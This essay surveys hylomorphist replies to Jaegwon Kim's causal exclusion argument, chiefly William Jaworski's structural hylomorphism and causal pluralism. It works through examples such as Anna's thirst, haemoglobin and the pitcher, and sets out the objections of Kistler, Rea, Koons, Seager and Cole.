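# Hylomorphic responses to the causal exclusion argument

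## What does the causal exclusion argument say?

According to the causal exclusion argument in the philosophy of mind, mental states have no effects of their own, because physical states already produce every effect. Norman Malcolm gave an early version in 1968, and Jaegwon Kim developed it into the form philosophers now discuss. Some philosophers answer Kim with hylomorphism, a doctrine that goes back to Aristotle. On this view, a thing such as a horse is matter organised by a form, and the form is as real as the matter. Their answer matters beyond the mind because the exclusion argument applies to anything with physical parts and an organisation, from a protein to a trained neural network.

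Anna is thirsty, so she walks into the kitchen and switches on the kettle. If asked why, she would say that she wanted tea. A physiologist could explain the same movement differently: neurons fired in Anna's motor cortex, signals travelled down her arm, and a muscle pulled her finger against the switch. Moore's *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* gives a similar example, in which Marvin is crying both because his gecko died and because a physical process made his lacrimal sac release tears. In daily life, people don't feel they have to choose between such explanations. But if the firing of the neurons was enough by itself to move Anna's finger, it is hard to see what her thirst added.

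Kim's problem concerns properties, whereas Descartes's concerned how an immaterial soul could push a body. Most philosophers have given up immaterial souls, but that does not solve Kim's problem. Even if Anna's thirst is an event in her brain, and this event moved her finger, it might have done so only because of its electrical properties, and not because it was thirst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) compares this to a soprano shattering a glass with a high note. The sound may have a meaning, but it breaks the glass only because of its acoustic properties. If desires likewise move our bodies only because of their physical properties, then nobody ever acts because of what they want.

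### The argument step by step

Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, states the argument in terms of mental properties, but its logic depends very little on their being mental. So let E1 be any higher-level property, such as Anna's thirst, and let B1 be its physical base, a state of her brain. Let E2 be a later higher-level property, such as her decision to make tea, and let B2 be its physical base.

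1. Suppose that E1 causes E2.
2. E2 rests on B2. Once B2 is in place E2 has to occur, whatever happened earlier.
3. E1 and B2 therefore both seem responsible for E2. Kim sees one way to keep both: E1 brings about E2 by bringing about B2.
4. E1 rests on B1, and B1 is sufficient for B2.
5. E1 and B1 are different properties, so B2 now has two sufficient causes at the same moment.
6. Either E1 and B1 overdetermine B2, as two bullets that reach the heart together overdetermine a death, or one of them is redundant and does not cause B2 after all.
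7. Overdetermination cannot be the normal case. Dropping B1 does not help, because B2 is a physical event and must have some physical cause. So E1 has to go.

Step 3 relies on the general principle that the only way to change a property that rests on a base is to change the base. For example, a restorer who wants to make a painting more beautiful has to do something to the paint. Where the effect is already physical, like the movement of Anna's finger, Kim can skip this step and begin at step 4. He needs step 3 for cases in which one thought leads to another.

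Kim defends step 4 in two ways. The first takes a cause to be something sufficient for its effect. B1 is sufficient for E1, and E1 is by assumption sufficient for B2, so B1 is sufficient for B2. The second takes a cause to be something without which the effect would not have happened. Without B1 there would have been no E1, and without E1 there would have been no B2, so without B1 there would have been no B2. The second argument is weaker, because if one neuron in Anna's brain had fired a millisecond later, she would presumably still have been thirsty, even without B1.

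The only remaining causal chain runs from B1 to B2. E1 and E2 accompany B1 and B2 but are not part of the chain. Kim compares E1 and E2 to the successive shadows of a moving car. The shadows follow one another with perfect regularity, and someone who saw only the shadows might think each one caused the next.

In *The Material Mind*, Kistler objects to step 3. He argues that E1 and B2 may both determine E2 without competing, because E1 causes E2 while B2 constitutes it. Similarly, there is an equilateral triangle on the paper both because he drew it and because the triangle has equal angles, and these explanations don't compete. The objection looks sound, and if it is, thoughts can cause thoughts without first causing brain states. But it does little to resolve the case of Anna and her kettle. Kistler concedes that a decision to close a window has to change the state of some motor neurons,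 so he too must deal with the second half of the argument.

### What supports the premises

Kim argues that four claims together leave no room for mental causation: supervenience, causal closure, the distinctness of mental and physical properties, and the exclusion principle. The hylomorphist William Jaworski works with a version that has five claims.

*Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument* (Mendola 2022) gives a simple version of supervenience, on which there is no difference in higher-level properties without a difference in base properties. Kim's version is stronger because he adds that the base properties determine the higher-level ones. Someone who rejects supervenience must allow that two people could be alike in every particle while only one of them is thirsty. The evidence for supervenience includes the effects of brain surgery and drugs on what people think and feel,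 and the expectation that two physically identical systems will behave identically. Even C. D. Broad, who in the 1920s defended the view that minds have properties no physical theory could predict, accepted supervenience.

Causal closure is the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. It is an empirical claim, and the best case for it is a track record. Physicists and physiologists have traced the causes of a great many physical events, and not once have they had to bring in an irreducibly mental cause. Gaps remain, but it would be odd if the remaining gaps were the ones that minds fill. Some writers also appeal to the conservation of energy. That argument is weaker than it looks, because conservation laws do not dictate which kinds of energy exist, and Broad pointed out that a mind might redistribute the energy in a brain without altering the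 total. Closure alone does not exclude a second, nonphysical cause working alongside the physical one. (Some philosophers defend stronger principles, on which the smallest parts and their laws settle everything, but Kim's argument can do without them.)

The usual argument for distinctness is multiple realisability. Octopuses and cats can presumably be in pain, although their nervous systems are very different from a human's and from each other's. If pain were the same property as some human neural state, an octopus without that state could not be in pain. So pain seems to be a higher-level property that many physical states can realise.

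According to the exclusion principle, an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at that time, unless it is genuinely overdetermined. The standard example of overdetermination is the firing squad. Such cases are rare, and they require two separate processes to converge on one effect. If every human action were like that, each finger movement would involve a fresh coincidence, which most philosophers find incredible. But two causes coincide in this sense only if they are independent, and Anna's thirst and the state of her brain are not. The exclusion principle has the least secure support of the four claims, and many of Kim's critics target it.

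### The usual ways out

Kim himself chose reduction. He first defines thirst by its causal role, as the state that lack of water causes and that in turn causes drinking. He then looks for the neural state that plays this role in human beings. Each instance of human thirst is an instance of that neural state and has all of its causal powers, so there is no separate mental cause to compete with the neural one. Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, likewise holds that every mental property is a physical property. Kim acknowledged two drawbacks of his version. Thirst as a general kind divides into as many causal kinds as it has realisers, and he did not believe that the felt quality of an experience can be defined by a causal role.

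Other philosophers accept overdetermination but deny that it is a problem. Kistler reports that some of them call it dependent overdetermination. On their view, the thirst and the brain state are each sufficient for the movement, but the thirst depends on the brain state, whereas two marksmen act independently. Karen Bennett also keeps both causes, but she denies that they overdetermine the effect, because the physical cause necessitates the mental one. Both views remove the coincidence, but neither yet explains what the mental cause contributes.

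One can also deny closure. Some philosophers of science find signs in chemistry that whole molecules affect the behaviour of their parts, and Kistler suggests that in a chaotic brain no knowable earlier physical state would determine the later one. His suggestion bears on closure only if what is unpredictable in principle is also physically undetermined. He acknowledges that this is a further assumption, and anyone who thinks that particles have exact positions whether or not they can be measured will reject it.

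Difference-making accounts redefine a cause as a factor whose variation, with other relevant factors held fixed, changes the effect. In 2009 Christian List and Peter Menzies argued that on such an account the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others. Anna would still have switched on the kettle if a few of her neurons had fired differently but she had still been thirsty, and she would not have done so if she had not been thirsty. So her thirst, rather than her exact neural state, makes the difference to her action.

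Anna's finger would presumably still move if one could remove her thirst while holding her brain fixed, but supervenience makes that test impossible to run. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, examines a theory on which one variable causes another if at least one accurate model represents it as doing so. On this theory, a model may contain only variables that someone could in principle set independently. A property and the base that necessitates it therefore never belong in the same model, but each can be a cause in a model of its own. Weslake concludes that the exclusion principle is false on the best formulation of this theory, but that the way it comes out false exposes a weakness in the theory.

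Kim replies to all such accounts that a cause produces, or generates, its effect, and that counterfactual dependence is too weak to capture this. Much of the dispute is about whether he is right. If causes are difference-makers, there is little reason to believe the exclusion principle. Those who accept Kim's view of causation will want to know what thirst produces that neurons do not. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, doubts that even this view supports Kim's argument, and argues that the premises fit no systematic theory of causation.

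### Why form is at risk as well as mind

None of these replies involves form. Kim's argument should worry followers of Aristotle because of what form is supposed to do.

Aristotle introduced matter and form to explain change. When a horse eats grass and the grass becomes horseflesh, the matter persists but loses one form and acquires another. Simpson, in *Hylomorphism* (2023), lists the roles that philosophers in this tradition have given to form. The first is to make a thing the kind of thing it is by fixing its essential properties and causal powers. A causal power is a capacity to bring about or undergo a change under certain conditions. Wilson, in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), gives the example of a magnet, which attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls when dropped because it has mass. Several contemporary hylomorphists, including Jaworski, understand form as structure,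 the way a thing's materials are organised.

Structure is a higher-level property of the kind Kim's reasoning applies to. Kistler gives the example of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. Its overall shape enables it to take up oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues. The amino acid sequences that form this shape differ between species, and only nine of some 140 positions hold the same amino acid in all of them. So the shape is multiply realisable, as pain is. Call the shape E1 and the arrangement of atoms in one particular molecule B1. B1 seems sufficient for the binding of oxygen, so by Kim's argument E1 is not a cause of it.

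Some philosophers welcome this, because biologists and geologists cite higher-level causes all the time, and an argument that eliminates those causes has presumably gone wrong somewhere. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that the causal claims of biology can be questioned too. Kim responded that the interesting question is how higher-level properties could be causes, not whether they are. That seems right, since we can be confident that haemoglobin's shape has effects without being able to explain how it has them.

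The Eleatic Principle, that to be real is to have causal power, makes the exclusion argument more threatening to hylomorphists. It is named after the visitor from Elea who proposes it in Plato's *Sophist*. One can dispute the principle, since many people believe in numbers, which have no causal power. But a hylomorphist is badly placed to dispute it in the case of form. People who believe in mental states have other reasons to do so, starting with the fact that they have them, whereas nobody feels a form. The reason to believe in forms is that they explain something, above all why a thing has the powers it has. If the atoms of a horse and their arrangement already account for all its powers, its form has nothing left to explain, and by the Eleatic Principle the form does not exist.

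Kim's argument has a rough precedent in the seventeenth century, when Robert Boyle set out to give mechanical explanations of the phenomena that the scholastics had attributed to forms. Henry Oldenburg of the Royal Society congratulated him on having "driven out that drivel of substantial forms". If Kim's argument works, it rules out forms as causes in general, without the case-by-case explanations Boyle had to give.

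### Weak and strong emergence

The hylomorphist's natural reply is that an organised whole has powers of its own. Wilson distinguishes two senses of this claim. She calls a feature emergent if it depends on a physical base at each moment but is distinct from that base and has its own causal efficacy.

In weak emergence, the powers of the higher-level feature are a proper subset of the powers of its base. Anna's brain state can move her finger towards a switch and produce a particular trace on an electrode. Her thirst has the first power but not the second, since another brain state could have realised the same thirst and left a different trace. The thirst and the brain state are therefore distinct, because the brain state has a power that the thirst lacks, but only one power is exercised when the finger moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a man stepping on a woman's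 toe. He hurts her and his foot hurts her, but nobody counts this as overdetermination. Weak emergence is compatible with both physicalism and causal closure.

In strong emergence, the higher-level feature has at least one power that its base lacks. This is incompatible with physicalism, and it also seems to conflict with closure. If Anna's thirst moved a single ion in a neuron through such a power, and the ion would not have moved otherwise, then the physical causes of that movement were not sufficient.

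Whether an objection to the argument succeeds depends largely on what the base includes. Kim accepts that wholes can do what their parts cannot. Kistler quotes him as saying that the properties of wholes "can, and in general do, have their own causal powers" beyond those of the parts. Kim could therefore agree that no single atom in haemoglobin carries oxygen from the lungs to the tissues. But his base, B1, includes all the atoms, their properties and every relation among them. Wilson similarly includes in the atomic level vast numbers of atoms in highly complex arrangements, such as might make up a rock or a person. If a hylomorphist objects that the physicist left out the arrangement, a defender of the argument can reply that the base already includes it.

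Both kinds of emergence create a problem for the hylomorphist. If form is weakly emergent, it has only powers that the arranged matter already has, and it is hard to answer Bernard Williams's remark that hylomorphism is a "polite form of materialism". If form is strongly emergent, it adds powers of its own, and the hylomorphist has to challenge closure and the track record that supports it. Jaworski wants to avoid both outcomes. Simpson reports that Jaworski accepts that higher-level conditions supervene on lower-level ones, and expects the same physical laws to hold inside organisms as outside them, but denies that the lower level determines the higher. This denial does not obviously block Kim's argument, because step 4 requires only that B1 never occurs without E1, and supervenience guarantees that whether or not B1 makes E1 occur.

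## How can a structured whole have powers that its parts lack?

In *Structure and the Metaphysics of Mind* (quoted in Seager's 2016 review of the book), Jaworski explains what he means by structure with the example of a man called Godehard, who is squashed in a leakproof bag with several tons of force. Beforehand, the bag contains a human being who can think and feel. Afterwards it does not, although every particle is still there. According to Jaworski, the squashing changed only how the materials were organised, so their organisation must explain both why there was a human being in the bag and what he could do.

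Kim could agree with all of this, because his physical base already includes the arrangement of the particles. The example doesn't settle whether organisation is more than particles and their relations. Jaworski thinks it is, because of his account of what a structure is.

### A power to configure

In *Hylomorphism and the Metaphysics of Structure* (2014) and later work, Jaworski identifies structure with a power to configure materials, whereas people tend to imagine it as something static, like the layout of atoms in a crystal. He thinks all properties are powers. A diamond's hardness, for example, is its capacity to scratch glass, among other things. Most powers can go unused, as when a lump of salt never meets the water that would dissolve it. Jaworski explains in *Psychology Without a Mental-Physical Dichotomy* that structures are the exception, since a living thing configures its materials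 for as long as it exists, while matter and energy flow in and out. He borrows a comparison from Jonathan Miller, who pointed out that a fountain keeps its shape only by constantly renewing its water. An animal does the same, but its engine is part of its body, unlike a fountain's pump, which is separate from the fountain.

Jaworski draws on the philosopher Peter van Inwagen to explain which materials belong to a whole. In van Inwagen's example, Alice drinks a cup of sweet tea. A carbon atom from the sugar passes through her intestinal wall, travels in her blood to a muscle in her arm, takes part in the reactions that power the muscle, and leaves her lungs in a molecule of carbon dioxide. The atom was briefly part of Alice because it was caught up in her life. In Jaworski's version, materials compose a whole when and only when an individual configures them.

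The individual that configures Alice's materials is Alice herself, not her structure. In the blog post *Hylomorphism and Emergence*, Jaworski insists that a living thing has a structure but is not one. This protects him from the crude objection that a form is a ghostly extra part that pushes atoms around. Alice digests sugar, not her structure, just as a diamond scratches a window, not its hardness. His view is still odd, because Alice has to exist to configure anything, and she exists only if something configures her materials. Jaworski replies that neither comes first, since she begins to exist exactly when the configuring begins. That is consistent, but it does little to explain what configuring is. When a reader of the blog asked whether it meant that the whole determines its parts, Jaworski was reluctant to say yes or no without a definition of "determination".

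### Which properties are emergent?

Godehard's remains weigh as much as he did, so his mass does not depend on his structure, but his ability to think does. Jaworski calls properties that depend on structure emergent, and he gives three marks for recognising them.

- They are first-order.
- They are not epiphenomenal, which means that they make a distinctive contribution to what their bearer does.
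- Their bearer has them because of its organisation.

A second-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, gives the example of dormitivity, the property of having some property that causes sleep. Dormitivity itself doesn't seem to cause sleep, since the chemistry of the particular pill seems to cause it entirely. Kim's definition of thirst by its causal role has the same result, since the neural state causes everything that thirst is supposed to cause. Jaworski refuses to define mental properties this way and takes them to be powers in their own right.

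Many emergentists would add that lower-level systems produce emergent properties. Jaworski deliberately leaves this claim out because he thinks that emergent properties come from structure and that nothing more basic generates structure. He therefore does not need to explain how neurons generate thirst. A critic may think this avoids the hard question.

The three marks define an emergent property but do not show that any exist. Kim would deny that anything beyond the physical base has the second mark. So Jaworski needs examples, and his favourite is DNA. A strand of DNA has certain atomic properties wherever it is. Inside a cell it also contributes to making proteins, and so becomes a gene. Jaworski counts this as a new property, which the strand acquires by becoming part of a structured whole.

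As part of his own theory of powers, Jaworski accepts John Heil's point that one power can show itself differently with different partners. A ball's roundness, for example, is responsible both for its rolling across a hard surface and for its denting a soft one. This suggests a more modest description, on which the DNA may gain no new powers in the cell, and the cell only supplies the partners it needs to exercise the powers it already has. Biochemists can get DNA to direct the making of proteins in a test tube by adding the right molecules from a cell.

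Jaworski has a stricter test. A genuine whole must do something that nobody could fully describe and explain by appeal to its parts. When Alice and Benny dance a tango, they do something neither could do alone, but they do not create a third dancer. Each adjusts to the other, and that explains the whole dance. In the comments on Jaworski's post *The Hylomorphic Mind (Part 2)*, a reader, Eric Thomson, offered a harder case, in which two neurons oscillate when synapses connect them, although neither oscillates alone. Thomson saw no reason to believe in a further individual, the system, on top of the two connected neurons. Jaworski suspected that in this case there was none, and that the oscillation only manifested powers the two neurons already had. He also would not say whether water has powers that hydrogen, oxygen and their electrons cannot explain.

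These answers raise the question of why billions of connected neurons need a structure of their own if two do not. Seager presses a similar point with a triangle of steel rods held together by tight springs. The triangle keeps its shape against outside forces and could not do so if the steel were arranged differently, yet it hardly seems to be an individual in Jaworski's sense. Seager suggests that the difference must be that the rods and their relations fully explain the triangle, whereas an organism's parts and their relations do not fully explain the organism, and Jaworski has to defend the claim about organisms.

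### How the body's parts embody its powers

Jaworski thinks mental powers can be emergent without interfering with the brain. His view is a form of structural hylomorphism, on which parts keep the powers they have outside the whole, and the structure of the whole organises them. Roger Sperry, a classic emergentist, held that higher-level powers trump or nullify the powers of lower-level things, whereas Jaworski thinks higher-level powers depend on them. Builders can use bricks and timbers only because these keep their shape under load, and an organism can use molecules only because they go on behaving like molecules. So nothing an organism does violates the laws that govern its particles.

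His embodiment thesis goes further. It concerns activities, which he thinks also have structures. The same muscle fibres may contract in a spasm and in throwing a baseball, but in the throw the person coordinates the contractions with one another and with the ball. Jaworski holds that every activity of a structured individual, including thinking and feeling, consists of the individual's parts and surroundings exercising their powers in a coordinated way. He says that the parts embody the individual's power to engage in the activity, as the limbic system embodies the power to feel emotions. On his view, no one could be angry, even in a world with different laws of nature, unless their parts were active in the right way.

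Jaworski denies that this reduces anger to physiology, because the coordination is something over and above the events that a person coordinates. His evidence is pseudobulbar affect, a condition in which people suddenly laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad. Parts of their nervous systems are active as they would be in a real emotion, but the activity lacks the coordination that would make it an emotion. The condition counts against identifying sadness with activity in the circuits that produce crying, but not against identifying it with a wider pattern of brain activity, since these patients' brains presumably differ somewhere from the brains of sad people.

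The embodiment thesis gives Jaworski an advantage over Sperry, since he does not have to predict that physiologists will find neurons breaking physical laws. But the thesis also makes it harder to say what structure adds, and some critics conclude that structure does not move matter. Skrzypek raises a related worry in *Three Concerns for Structural Hylomorphism*, that Jaworski's view and others like it risk collapsing into a familiar account of material objects.

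### Powers that unite other powers

A more exact account of how a power of the whole relates to the powers of its parts comes from Rea (2012), in *Hylomorphism Reconditioned*. Like Jaworski, Michael Rea identifies forms with powers, though he usually calls them natures. On his definition, a power of a whole unites the powers of its parts if five conditions hold:

1. The power is intrinsic to the whole.
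2. Each of the powers it unites is the nature of at least one part.
3. The power either is a certain kind of cooperation among the powers of the parts, or exists in virtue of that cooperation.
4. Every intrinsic power of the whole that depends on this cooperation is the same as the uniting power, reduces to it, or at least partly depends on it.
5. The uniting power does not itself depend on some further intrinsic power of the whole.

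Rea's example is being human, if that is a biological nature. If all of Godehard's particles were forced into a one-quart container, they would still interact, but not in the way that makes a human being. When they do interact in that way, he can reason, grow and dance, and each of these abilities depends on his being human. Rea thinks an ordinary chemical bond would not qualify. He says hydrogen chloride and carbon monoxide have the same kind of bond but very different powers, so the nature of each must be something more encompassing than the bond.

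The third condition causes the trouble. Koons (2014), in *Staunch vs. Faint-Hearted Hylomorphism*, objects that Rea calls the natures of substances fundamental while grounding them in the powers of the parts. (One thing grounds another when the second exists in virtue of the first.) Koons thinks these claims conflict. If he means that they are inconsistent, the objection seems too quick, because Rea says explicitly that "fundamental" does not mean ungrounded. He means that a fundamental power marks a real joint in nature, does not reduce to other powers, and grounds further ones. A power could do all this and still be grounded in the powers of the parts.

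But dependence is all that Kim's argument needs. If the cooperation of Godehard's parts is sufficient for his being human, it is also sufficient for whatever his being human is sufficient for. Rea may have explained what makes Godehard one thing, but he has not shown that this one thing does any work of its own. (To be fair, that was not his aim.)

Koons sees a much wider problem. If the powers of a whole come entirely from its parts and their spatial relations, no composite thing has any fundamental powers. But if the whole does have fundamental powers, it is hard to see why it is still made of those parts rather than being a separate entity that interacts with them, which would be dualism. He asks whether he or his parts move the pointer when he stands on a scale, and answers that some powers migrate from the parts to the whole. Simpson also argues that a whole can have irreducible powers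 only if its form transforms its matter. Jaworski cannot say this, because he holds that the parts keep their powers.

### What Kim concedes

Kim also gives the example of a table with a mass of ten kilograms. The table can make a scale read ten kilograms, and no leg, screw or molecule of it can do that. Kim readily grants that the table has a causal power that none of its parts has. This is no problem for physicalism, because the table's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts.

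Most powers are not simple sums, and Kim accounts for these with what he calls micro-based properties. A thing has such a property if it divides completely into parts a1, a2 and so on, where a1 has property P1, a2 has property P2, and so on, and all the parts stand in some relation R. Being a water molecule is a simple example, where the parts are two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, and R is the way they bond. R can be as complicated as one likes. Block quotes Kim's conclusion that "we must grant novel causal powers to micro-based properties at higher levels". These powers are novel because none of the constituent properties has them. Kim can accept them because he takes a micro-based property to be identical with a configuration of parts, so the two do not compete as causes.

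Hylomorphists must therefore show that Godehard has a power that his particles lack, even taking into account every relation between them. In his paper on emergence, Kim likewise separates the claim that emergent properties are novel from the claim that they bring new causal powers into the world.

Block objects to Kim's position that a rigid body obeys the same laws of motion whether it is made of diamond or glass. The molecules of the two materials are arranged very differently, so rigidity cannot be identical with both arrangements. Kim would probably divide rigidity into several properties, but Block sees no good reason to, and he rejects the exclusion principle instead. Hylomorphists can use a version of this argument. Alice's structure persists while the atoms in her body are replaced, so it cannot be identical with the configuration of any particular atoms. This shows that her structure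 is distinct from each configuration she passes through, but not that it can do anything that her atoms, in their present configuration, cannot.

### Is structure basic?

Jaworski argues for more than this, starting from ontological naturalism, the view that empirical investigation is our best guide to what exists. He holds that we should believe something exists if our best explanations refer to it and we cannot replace those explanations. Biologists refer to organisation all the time. Jaworski quotes a college textbook by Neil Campbell, who writes that a cell is much more than a bag of molecules. Jaworski complains that philosophers such as David Armstrong and Heil use organisation without "paying the necessary ontological bill".

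When biologists say that a cell is more than a bag of molecules, they may mean only that the molecules have to be in the right places. In that case, Kim's relation R is all the structure needed for the textbook's account. Jaworski agrees that scientific explanations need careful interpretation, so he cannot settle the matter by quoting them.

Jaworski's better argument is that explanations of living behaviour resist reduction, in which a theory of the parts takes over all the descriptive and explanatory work of a theory of the whole. He distinguishes reduction from functional analysis, which explains how a system works by describing what its parts do. Physiologists explain running partly by the circulation of blood, circulation by the pumping of the heart, and pumping by the contraction of muscle cells, perhaps all the way down to electrons. Jaworski accepts every step. But somebody who runs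 to stay fit also has a reason for running, and Jaworski does not think a description of their muscle cells can replace that reason.

Austin's *A Biologically Informed Hylomorphism* gives a more detailed example. As an embryo develops, genes switch one another on and off, and biologists model the possible states of such a network as a landscape whose valleys are stable patterns of gene activity, towards which development tends. The shape of the landscape helps biologists predict which bodily forms will develop and how likely each one is. This shape belongs to the system as a whole, and different sets of genes can share it. The example at least makes clear what the higher-level description adds. But biologists construct the landscape from the genes and their interactions, so a physicalist will say that it too is just R. Austin argues that the landscape has explanatory power of its own, but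 he treats this only as a defeasible reason to think that it has causal power of its own.

Jaworski also attacks what he calls the property exhaustion thesis. On this thesis, if a thing divides completely into certain parts, and its activities into exercises of their powers, then it has no properties other than theirs. He replies that throwing a baseball also involves the coordination of the thrower's muscles, which is not a property of the parts taken on their own. He is right about that, but if the thesis concerns only the properties that parts have individually, the ten-kilogram table is already a counterexample. If the thesis also covers relations between the parts, the coordination seems to be one of those relations, and Jaworski has given no independent reason to think otherwise.

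Jaworski takes structure as primitive, defining it by what it does rather than in more basic terms. It makes things what they are, helps to explain their powers, and unifies their parts. Closer To Truth's *Jaworski's Hylomorphism* raises the objection that this almost builds the conclusion into the definition. The objection would be decisive if Jaworski let nothing count against his view, but he says that hylomorphism will turn out to be false if physics can exhaustively describe biological and psychological structures. Seager finds this alarming, because on Jaworski's view conscious beings would then not be individuals and would have no causal efficacy of their own.

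Seager also suspects that Jaworski's view already faces a serious problem. Jaworski accepts that the physical state of the world necessitates all structure, and denies only that it explains all structure. A physicalist can therefore identify Godehard with his particles in their arrangement, and treat the rest as a gap in our explanations. If biologists can never do without structure in their explanations, that would be good evidence that structure is real, but much weaker evidence that it does anything the arranged particles do not. Jaworski needs the further premise that explanations which cannot replace one another can pick out different causes.

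## Can mental and physical causes share an action without competing?

Jaworski gets that further premise from causal pluralism, the view that there are different kinds of causal relation, which need not compete. In *Hylomorphism and Mental Causation*, Jaworski (2005) had already suggested that Aristotelians before Descartes may have had no modern mind-body problem partly because they understood causation differently. He later developed this suggestion into an answer to Kim.

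### Five claims that cannot all be true

In The Brains Blog's *Hylomorphism and the Problem of Mental Causation (Part 1)*, Jaworski presents the problem as a set of five claims, each of which seems reasonable:

1. Some causes of actions are mental.
2. Some causes of actions are physical.
3. The mental causes are not the same as the physical ones.
4. An action with more than one cause is overdetermined.
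5. Actions are not overdetermined.

The first three claims imply that Anna's switching on the kettle has at least two causes, while the last two imply that it has at most one. Kim rejects claim 3, and philosophers who accept dependent overdetermination reject claim 5. Jaworski cannot reject claims 1 or 3, because he thinks mental properties are emergent and make a contribution of their own. He cannot reject claim 2 either, because he thinks organisms depend on their molecules continuing to behave like molecules. He also accepts claim 5. He argues that if a pitcher's throw were overdetermined, it could have happened without any intention to throw, or without any activity in the pitcher's nervous system, and he finds both incredible. Claim 4 is therefore the only one he can reject.

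As it stands, claim 4 looks plainly false. Jayarava, a reader of the blog, could not think of a single event with only one cause. Jaworski replied that philosophers take claim 4 for granted because they also assume that a cause is sufficient for its effect and that the mental and physical causes are independent of each other. Given both assumptions, an action with a mental cause and a physical cause has two independent sufficient causes and is therefore overdetermined.

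Jaworski already has grounds for denying independence. His embodiment thesis implies that nobody could be physically just like Anna, in surroundings like hers, without being thirsty. But Karen Bennett can say much the same without believing in forms. Jaworski's reply is distinctive because he denies a third assumption, that mental and physical causes are the same type of cause.

### Rationalising and triggering

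According to Jaworski, thoughts, feelings and perceptions rationalise actions, whereas neural events trigger the muscular subsystems that actions involve. Anna's thirst rationalises her trip to the kitchen, and a burst of activity in her motor cortex triggers the contractions that move her finger. He connects this with his account of structure. The thirst contributes as a way in which Anna's behaviour is organised, and the neural events contribute as some of the things that she organises. He then rewrites the first three claims:

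- 1′. Thoughts, feelings or perceptions rationalise actions.
- 2′. Events in the nervous system trigger muscular contractions.
- 3′. Rationalising causes are distinct from physiological triggers.

Claims are consistent if there is a possible situation in which they are all true, and Anna's is such a situation. Claim 4 is dropped. Claim 5 becomes two claims, that an action has at most one rationalising cause and that it has at most one trigger, and Jaworski can accept or reject either one. If Anna wanted to stretch her legs as well as to drink tea, her action had two rationalising causes, and no paradox follows.

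The three claims are easy to reconcile if "rationalise" means only that Anna's thirst makes it reasonable for her to switch on the kettle, but then even someone who thinks that mental states have no effects could accept them. Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Anna would also like to annoy her flatmate, who hates the kettle's noise, but on this occasion she only wants tea. Both desires make sense of what she does, but only her desire for tea led her to do it. Jaworski therefore needs rationalising to be a real causal relation. Cole (2019), in *Aristotelian Causal Pluralism and Mental Causation*, reads him this way and stresses that for a causal pluralist such relations hold whether or not anyone thinks about them.

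The rewriting also changes the effect from actions in claim 2 to muscular contractions in claim 2′, because the same contraction can occur in a spasm, which is not an action. But when Anna switches on the kettle, her finger moves, and one can still ask whether her thirst helped cause that movement. If it did not, her desires do not move her body. If it did, the thirst and the neural events have an effect in common, and Kim can ask his question again.

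### Kim's arrows and the drunk driver

Kim usually illustrates his argument with a diagram in which one arrow runs from E1 to E2 and another from B1 to B2. Jaworski thinks such diagrams wrongly suggest that there is only one kind of causal relation, because the arrows all look alike, and that this relation is triggering, in which one event sets off the next. In his own diagram, physiological, psychological, social and environmental conditions are all necessary factors in an action, and none of them is *the* cause. He told another reader that thoughts and feelings are not standalone causes. When Gabriel goes to the shop because he wants enough wine for a party, his action consists of his parts and the things around him exercising their powers in a coordinated way.

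This fits a desire that guides an action while it is going on. It fits less well with the desire Gabriel had that morning, when he put wine on his shopping list, because that desire came before the action, just as E1 comes before E2 in Kim's diagram. Kim's argument also does not depend on the diagram. Step 4 requires only that B1 is sufficient for B2, which can be true however many kinds of causal relation there are. Jaworski's complaint is a stronger objection to the exclusion principle. Kim believes that a cause produces its effect, and if rationalising is not a way of producing anything, then Anna's thirst is not a second producer of her action.

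To show that different kinds of cause need not compete, Jaworski compares them to a driver's high blood-alcohol level and a car's faulty brakes, which both contribute to a crash without overdetermining it. He thinks this is because they contribute in different ways, but a better explanation seems to be that neither is ordinarily sufficient on its own. A sober driver would have braked early enough to allow for the bad brakes, and good brakes would have made up for the drunk driver's slow reactions. If the driver has passed out and the brakes have failed completely, the alcohol and the brakes still contribute in different ways, but they overdetermine the crash because either would have been enough without the other. Causes can also contribute in the same way without overdetermining the result, as when two people push a car out of a ditch when neither could have moved it alone.

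In an earlier book, which Cole quotes, Jaworski gives a longer list of factors in a crash, including the design of the brakes, the slope of the road at a sharp bend, the lack of warning signs and the driver's drinking. A civil engineer will be interested in the road and a prosecutor in the drinking, and each is right about a real cause. But these causes are all partial too. The analogy would fit only if the physical cause of Anna's finger movement were insufficient without her thirst, and by causal closure it is sufficient. Jaworski can say that the physical cause never operates without the thirst, but this doesn't show that the thirst helps cause the movement, since Kim's car never moves in the sun without its shadow, which does nothing to move the car.

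Cole develops the point with the example of a pitcher whose nervous system a scientist has wired to a remote control. The pitcher has no intention of doing anything, but when the scientist works the controls, the pitcher's arm throws the ball. The triggers seem sufficient for the throw. Cole asks why they would not also be sufficient in an ordinary game, when the pitcher does intend to throw.

Jaworski would deny that the wired-up pitcher has performed an action. He cites the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who made conscious patients move their hands by applying an electrode to the motor cortex. They told him, "I didn't do that. You did." The patients evidently noticed a difference between being moved and acting, but that difference might lie in their brains as much as in anything over and above them. Cole's example also proves less than it seems to, because the last cause before an effect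 is often sufficient whatever came before it. A bullet through the heart kills no matter who fired it, but the shooter still caused the death. Similarly, in an ordinary game, the pitcher's intention may have led to the signals.

Saying so, however, raises another of Cole's questions, which is how the rationalising cause and the trigger are related. If the intention sets off the signals, it presumably does so through the neurons that underlie it, and their firing looks like one more trigger. If the intention instead runs alongside the signals, as Cole takes Jaworski to hold, it is hard to see what depends on it.

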